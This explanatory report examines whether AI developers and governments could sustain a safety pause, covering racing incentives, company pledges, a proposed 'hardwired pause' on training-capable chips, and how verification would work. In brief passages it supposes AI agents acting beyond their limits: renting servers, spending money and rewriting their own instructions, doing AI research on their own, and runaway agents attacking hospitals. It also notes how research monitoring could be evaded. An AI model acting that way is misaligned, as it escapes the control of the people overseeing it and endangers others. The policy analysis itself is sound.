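Every safeguard takes time or money. A robot maker that puts an off switch outside the fence, or an AI developer that delays a training run to look for flaws, falls behind a competitor that doesn't. Whether the safeguards last therefore depends partly on what rivals do and how much they know about each other.

### A game with two developers

Suppose companies A and B can each wait until their safeguards work or race ahead without them. The numbers show how good each outcome is for each company.

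| | B waits | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A waits** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A races** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Both companies do best if both wait. But a company that waits alone loses customers and still faces the danger its rival creates. Company A prefers to wait if it expects B to wait (a payoff of 4 against 3), and to race if it expects B to race (2 against 0). Both can end up racing without either being reckless, if each doubts that the other will wait.

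It doesn't take much doubt to make racing the better choice. If A thinks B will wait with probability *q*, waiting is worth 4*q* to A on average, and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*. Waiting is better only if *q* is above two-thirds. Waiting is harder to justify when there are more rivals. If a company has five rivals and each is independently 90% likely to wait, the chance that all five wait is 59%.

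The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines verification as one party's ability to attest to the actions of another. Suppose each company has a probability *d* of catching the other racing early enough to join in, in which case both get 2. A then prefers to wait if *q* is above 2(1 − *d*)/(3 − *d*).

| Chance of catching a rival in time | How sure A must be that B will wait |
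| --- | --- |
| 0% | 67% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 90% | 10% |

Good inspection can therefore replace most of the trust. It also helps when companies have more to gain from racing alone. If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, each company would race even if it were certain that the other would wait. With verification, a company that races in secret gets 5 if it isn't caught and 2 if it is, an average of 5 − 3*d*, where *d* is the chance of detection. That is less than the 4 it gets from waiting once *d* is above one in three.

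Pausing alone also puts a company further behind as AI takes over research. Rodriguez (2026), in a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that a company that pauses for a month today falls about a month behind. If AI could do all of a rival's research, the rival might get several months' work done in that time. She cites OpenAI's figure that its agents already do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work. Companies should therefore find it easier to agree on limits before they cross the threshold than afterwards.

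### What the companies have promised

The leading companies' own rules commit them to wait only under certain conditions. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable high-risk system without similar ones. How far it can relax them therefore depends on the least careful company able to build such a system, though OpenAI has promised to keep its safeguards stronger than that company's.

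Anthropic once promised to pause development if its safeguards weren't adequate. It dropped that pledge when it rewrote its policy in February 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A company with a large lead can pause without giving up much, so the old promise mattered most in a close race, where the new policy doesn't require a pause.

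According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic told investors in its October prospectus that it will accept embedded evaluators on its own, but that any other slowing has to apply across the industry. He also interprets the company as claiming that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in "closing the loop", which he equates with recursive self-improvement. Companies list almost every conceivable risk in a prospectus, so the document may overstate how worried Anthropic's managers are. The prospectus still gives shareholders a reason to complain if the company slows down alone.

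In 2026, however, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training for weeks without waiting for the other to do the same. Pausing alone for a short time therefore can't be as bad as the zero in the table, though neither company has tried a long pause.

### Who has asked for what

The Global Call for AI Red Lines asks governments to agree on international bans, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. The journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa announced it at the United Nations in September 2025. It had more than 200 prominent signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The call lets governments choose what to ban, but its organisers' examples include the Beijing scientists' rule on systems that copy or improve themselves.

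*We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, has urged countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until researchers know how to make it safe. Brakel, who directs policy at the Future of Life Institute, supports this position, which falls between a ban and a slowdown. On 24 September, three civil-society groups, CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, issued a joint statement on the same subject.

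Dario Amodei asked for a slowdown in his essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Under his plan, as Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* describes it, companies would first admit independent safety reviewers and then coordinate safety standards within democratic countries. Governments would eventually reach global agreements. Sam Altman and Elon Musk said they agreed. According to Fudan University, Anthropic had made a similar proposal in June for a way the leading developers could slow or pause frontier training together. Amodei's plan also includes strict limits on chip exports, which would slow China's companies in the meantime. This is a difficulty because China's government would have to sign the global agreement.

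The other two calls ask governments to prepare. "Pacing the Frontier" is the July 2026 letter from more than 1,300 AI company employees that prompted IFP's blueprint. It asks the US government only for the means to pace automated research through international coordination, a smaller request than its title suggests. In "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which the Finnish president's office published in late September, a group of heads of state called for countries to manage AI risk internationally. Brakel considers this the first time heads of state have recognised that companies can't manage the risks alone. He welcomes world leaders' calls for an international governance institution, but also wants countries to invest in hardware that could verify a future deal between the United States and China.

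Most of these calls leave open how a slowdown would work. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a plan for American companies that starts with a mandatory temporary pause on improving frontier models, including internal ones. The government could enforce the pause by making companies spend all their compute on running models for customers. Compliance would be simple to check, but the plan would bind only one country.

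### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a working paper on a pause that both superpowers could join. Three of them, the economist Barry Eichengreen, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explain the proposal in Mint, where they call it a "hardwired pause" because the limit is built into the chips.

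Chip makers would stop producing chips that can train frontier models. They could go on making inference-only chips, which run models that already exist. One kind has the weights of an approved model built into its circuits, so nobody can adjust them as training requires. Such chips already exist, but few customers want one when a better model comes out every few months. A pause would remove that drawback. Countries would phase out training-capable chips as the new ones arrived, though some could stay in internationally governed "scientific preserves" for declared research.

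Inference-only chips would directly affect AI systems' ability to build other machines. Holliday says in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that these chips would prevent the training of new models, whether a person or an earlier model tried to do it. They would not limit AI systems' ability to run themselves, because an agent on an approved chip could still rent servers, spend money and rewrite its own instructions.

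The plan depends on a few suppliers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Shipping each machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and its mirrors come from one German firm, Zeiss. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Three firms make the high-bandwidth memory. The survey concludes that governments could halt production and that nobody can currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips. Fithian says China has come closest to a domestic supply chain but still needs parts from abroad.

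#### Could it last ten years?

Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday think the pause could last a decade or more, depending heavily on how quickly training becomes more efficient, among other factors. According to Fithian, OpenAI probably needed more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra. The table shows how many chips of the same type a cheater would need to match that run in the same time.

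| Gain in training efficiency each year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
| 1.2 times | 40,000 | 16,000 |
| 1.5 times | 13,000 | 1,700 |
| 2 times | 3,100 | 98 |
| 3 times | 410 | 2 |

Training efficiency has roughly tripled each year recently. If that continued, the pause would become unenforceable well before its tenth year, but it would probably slow, because researchers need training-capable chips to test their ideas and most of those chips would be under guard or gone. Even so, a ten-year pause looks plausible only if efficiency grows by a factor of about 1.5 a year or less, so the pause needs limits on research as well as on chips.

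Limits on research are harder to enforce. AI agents running on permitted chips could keep looking for better algorithms, even if they couldn't run large experiments. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests using classifiers to scan what people and agents ask models to do, but running a model takes so few chips that monitoring would have to cover almost all chips. A cheater could also do the research on a small secret cluster and use the results later in a larger training run.

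More inference can also make up for less training. *Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that a model that tries repeatedly and reasons for longer might need only 10²⁴ training operations to reach a capability that takes 10²⁶ in a model that answers in one pass. If fast inference chips were plentiful, people could therefore get more out of approved models, and a cheater might need only a hundredth of the training for the same capability.

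#### How cheating would come to light

Nobody could detect someone training a small model on a single computer, but the evasion that matters is much larger. Training a model well beyond Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and the cheater would have to convince inspectors all that time that the chips were doing something else. If each chip and its cooling use 1.5 kilowatts, even 100,000 chips need 150 megawatts, as much as about 125,000 American homes.

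Chips also leave records when companies buy and sell them. Fithian notes that a business with $10 million of computer equipment has a strong reason to declare it, since it would otherwise lose the tax deduction. However, a census has to be very thorough. Suppose the world has 20 million training-capable chips and inspectors find 99% of them. The missing 200,000 would be enough for two runs the size of Astra's, though they would be less useful if scattered around the world. Still, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, although frontier models are far larger.

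The first few years would be the riskiest because new chips take years to design and make, and longer to replace the old ones. If a tenth of the old chips failed each year, 59% would still work after five years and 35% after ten, so countries would have to scrap them or keep monitoring them. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that states may not trust chip monitoring even if it works. As a last resort, they could switch the chips off and let rival states' inspectors confirm it, but they would then lose the income from running models. Inspectors could also work inside the companies. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes giving American and Chinese inspectors read-only access to messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, so they could check for things they couldn't learn from the chips, such as whether agents are doing AI research on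 their own.

A state could also leave the agreement openly. The forum post *AI breakout time* takes its central idea from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. The post argues that a pause at a higher level of capability leaves less warning, because better models help people build their successors faster. A hardwired pause would lengthen the warning over time, since a state that had scrapped its old chips would need to make new ones before it could train a large model.

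Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday think states could sustain the pause because they are in a repeated game. A state that cheated would gain now but lose the benefits of cooperation later. Many agreements survive this way, but the reasoning depends on there being a later round. A government that expected one secret training run to give it permanent military superiority wouldn't care much about losing future cooperation.

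### The case against joint limits

The most common objection is that the United States would lose to China. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has warned that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins the AI race, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. China's foreign ministry has dismissed American calls for pacing as "fear-mongering".

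ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* tests this objection with numbers. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them. Chinese developers learn from American models' answers, from published techniques and sometimes from stolen secrets. If American companies held each new model back for six more months, Chinese companies would also have to wait six more months to learn from it, so the gap might not change much. Limits on compute or automated research would shrink the American lead, but probably not eliminate it.

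This answers the objection well for delays and moderate limits, but not for a long stop by one country. On these figures, China would catch up in about half a year if American progress stopped, or somewhat later if Chinese companies struggled without anyone to follow. The hardwired pause proposal accepts this and considers only a plan in which both countries want to pause as long as each can verify that the other is pausing too.

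A pause could also concentrate power. If nobody may train a new frontier model, the companies that already have one face no new competitors. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday concede that these companies could become privileged monopolists unless regulators stop them. Fist and colleagues list the same danger among their reasons for caution about any new regulator. Some critics also fear that a body strong enough to enforce a worldwide pause could become a tyranny, or that a temporary pause would never end. An expiry date would help keep the pause temporary, but it would also let everyone prepare to race once the pause ended.

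A pause would also delay benefits. Ball warns in his newsletter Hyperdimensional that fear of recursive self-improvement could lead to bans on progress in fields such as biomedicine. He compares this to the climate movement's drift from opposing carbon emissions to opposing energy use. He also points out that an AI system that finds a software flaw hasn't created it, and that hostile governments may already know about it. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year. If better models would have prevented one in a hundred of those deaths, an 18-month delay would mean 150,000 more deaths. But a pause that lowered the chance of a catastrophe killing 30 million people by half a percentage point would save the same number of lives on average. Nobody knows either figure well enough to settle the matter, and researchers could keep using existing models during a pause.

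In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier. If he is right, a limit based on the frontier would be hard to define and enforce. A rule about which chips a factory may make would avoid that problem.

The biggest political obstacle is US President Donald Trump, who has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He also called the technology "almost completely good" and said that "we have to watch it". But in November Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence. Holliday thinks political willingness may be the hardest part of the hardwired pause, though he expects a severe cyberattack could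 change it quickly.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September 2026 the US and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Bessent said the channel was for national security incidents. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the AI talks had left out export controls.

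In November, Bessent said the United States had begun the work by establishing the dialogue. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He said they were still establishing the direct channel.

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA notes that no written statement included this. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and always keep AI under human control. In 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden had affirmed a narrower principle, human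 control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put it in writing.

By December 2026 the talks had produced a forum, a planned channel for warnings and an unwritten understanding about military decisions, but the governments had announced no inspections and no limits on training, automated research or chips. A warning channel can prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for example if one country's runaway agents attack the other's hospitals. But each government decides what to report, so the channel does little to help either side catch the other racing in secret.

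The chips that a joint pause would have to control are part of a US-China trade dispute. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that Beijing threatened countermeasures, and that an economist thought new controls on rare earths would wreck the trade truce.

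IFP recommended in August that the United States use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. Neither step would require anyone to slow down, so Trump could accept both without giving up his opposition to regulation. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
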